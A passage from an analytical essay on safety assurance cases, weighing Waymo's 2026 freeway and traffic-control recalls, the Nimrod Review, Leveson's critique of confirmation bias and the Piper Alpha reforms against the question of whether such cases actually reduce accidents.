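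The Burlingame incident may be the one that Wilkins places after the 6 November update. If so, one of the dates is wrong, and if the earlier date is right, the incident is not evidence that the update failed. On either date, the June software had been in place for months and had not solved the problem.

Waymo stopped its freeway service in every city. It calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents", says that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and points to its low crash rates. Those rates are poor evidence here because Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The reports also omit how many closures the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without an error.

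The second recall of 19 November concerned people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision. By Waymo's account, a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

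When a claim fails, a company can restore a valid case faster by narrowing the claim than by repairing the software. The freeway ban narrows the claim by removing freeways from the operational design domain. Waymo took a similar step itself in an earlier recall, 26E026, when, according to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 while it developed a full remedy. Widening the domain again requires new evidence. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the freeways.

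### The case against assurance cases

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", and the work became a paperwork exercise. They left over 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

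In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, gives a psychological explanation for such results. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. A deadline or a large investment makes this bias worse. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

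Defeaters are a partial reply, because they make the search for objections part of the work. They help less if the same team writes both the claims and the defeaters, since it may choose objections it already knows how to answer. An independent reviewer who gets credit for finding flaws is a better safeguard. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment.

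Independent review is harder when safety cases are kept secret. Waymo completes a safety case before a release, but its August 2025 release still introduced the school-bus defect. Without access to the safety case for that release, outsiders can't tell whether the argument left out school buses or relied on tests that were too weak.

The hardest objection to answer is that little evidence shows assurance cases reduce accidents. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. But it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and tightened the rules on emergency valves at about the same time, so a later fall in accidents can't be credited to assurance cases alone. Commercial aviation achieved its excellent safety record mainly through detailed development standards, without requiring an explicit assurance case for each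 aircraft's software.

Supporters can reply that aviation's standards draw on decades of experience with conventional software. No comparable experience exists for learned pedestrian detectors, so a developer can't show that one is safe just by following established rules. The developer also has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. This is a good reason to require an explicit argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument will prevent accidents.
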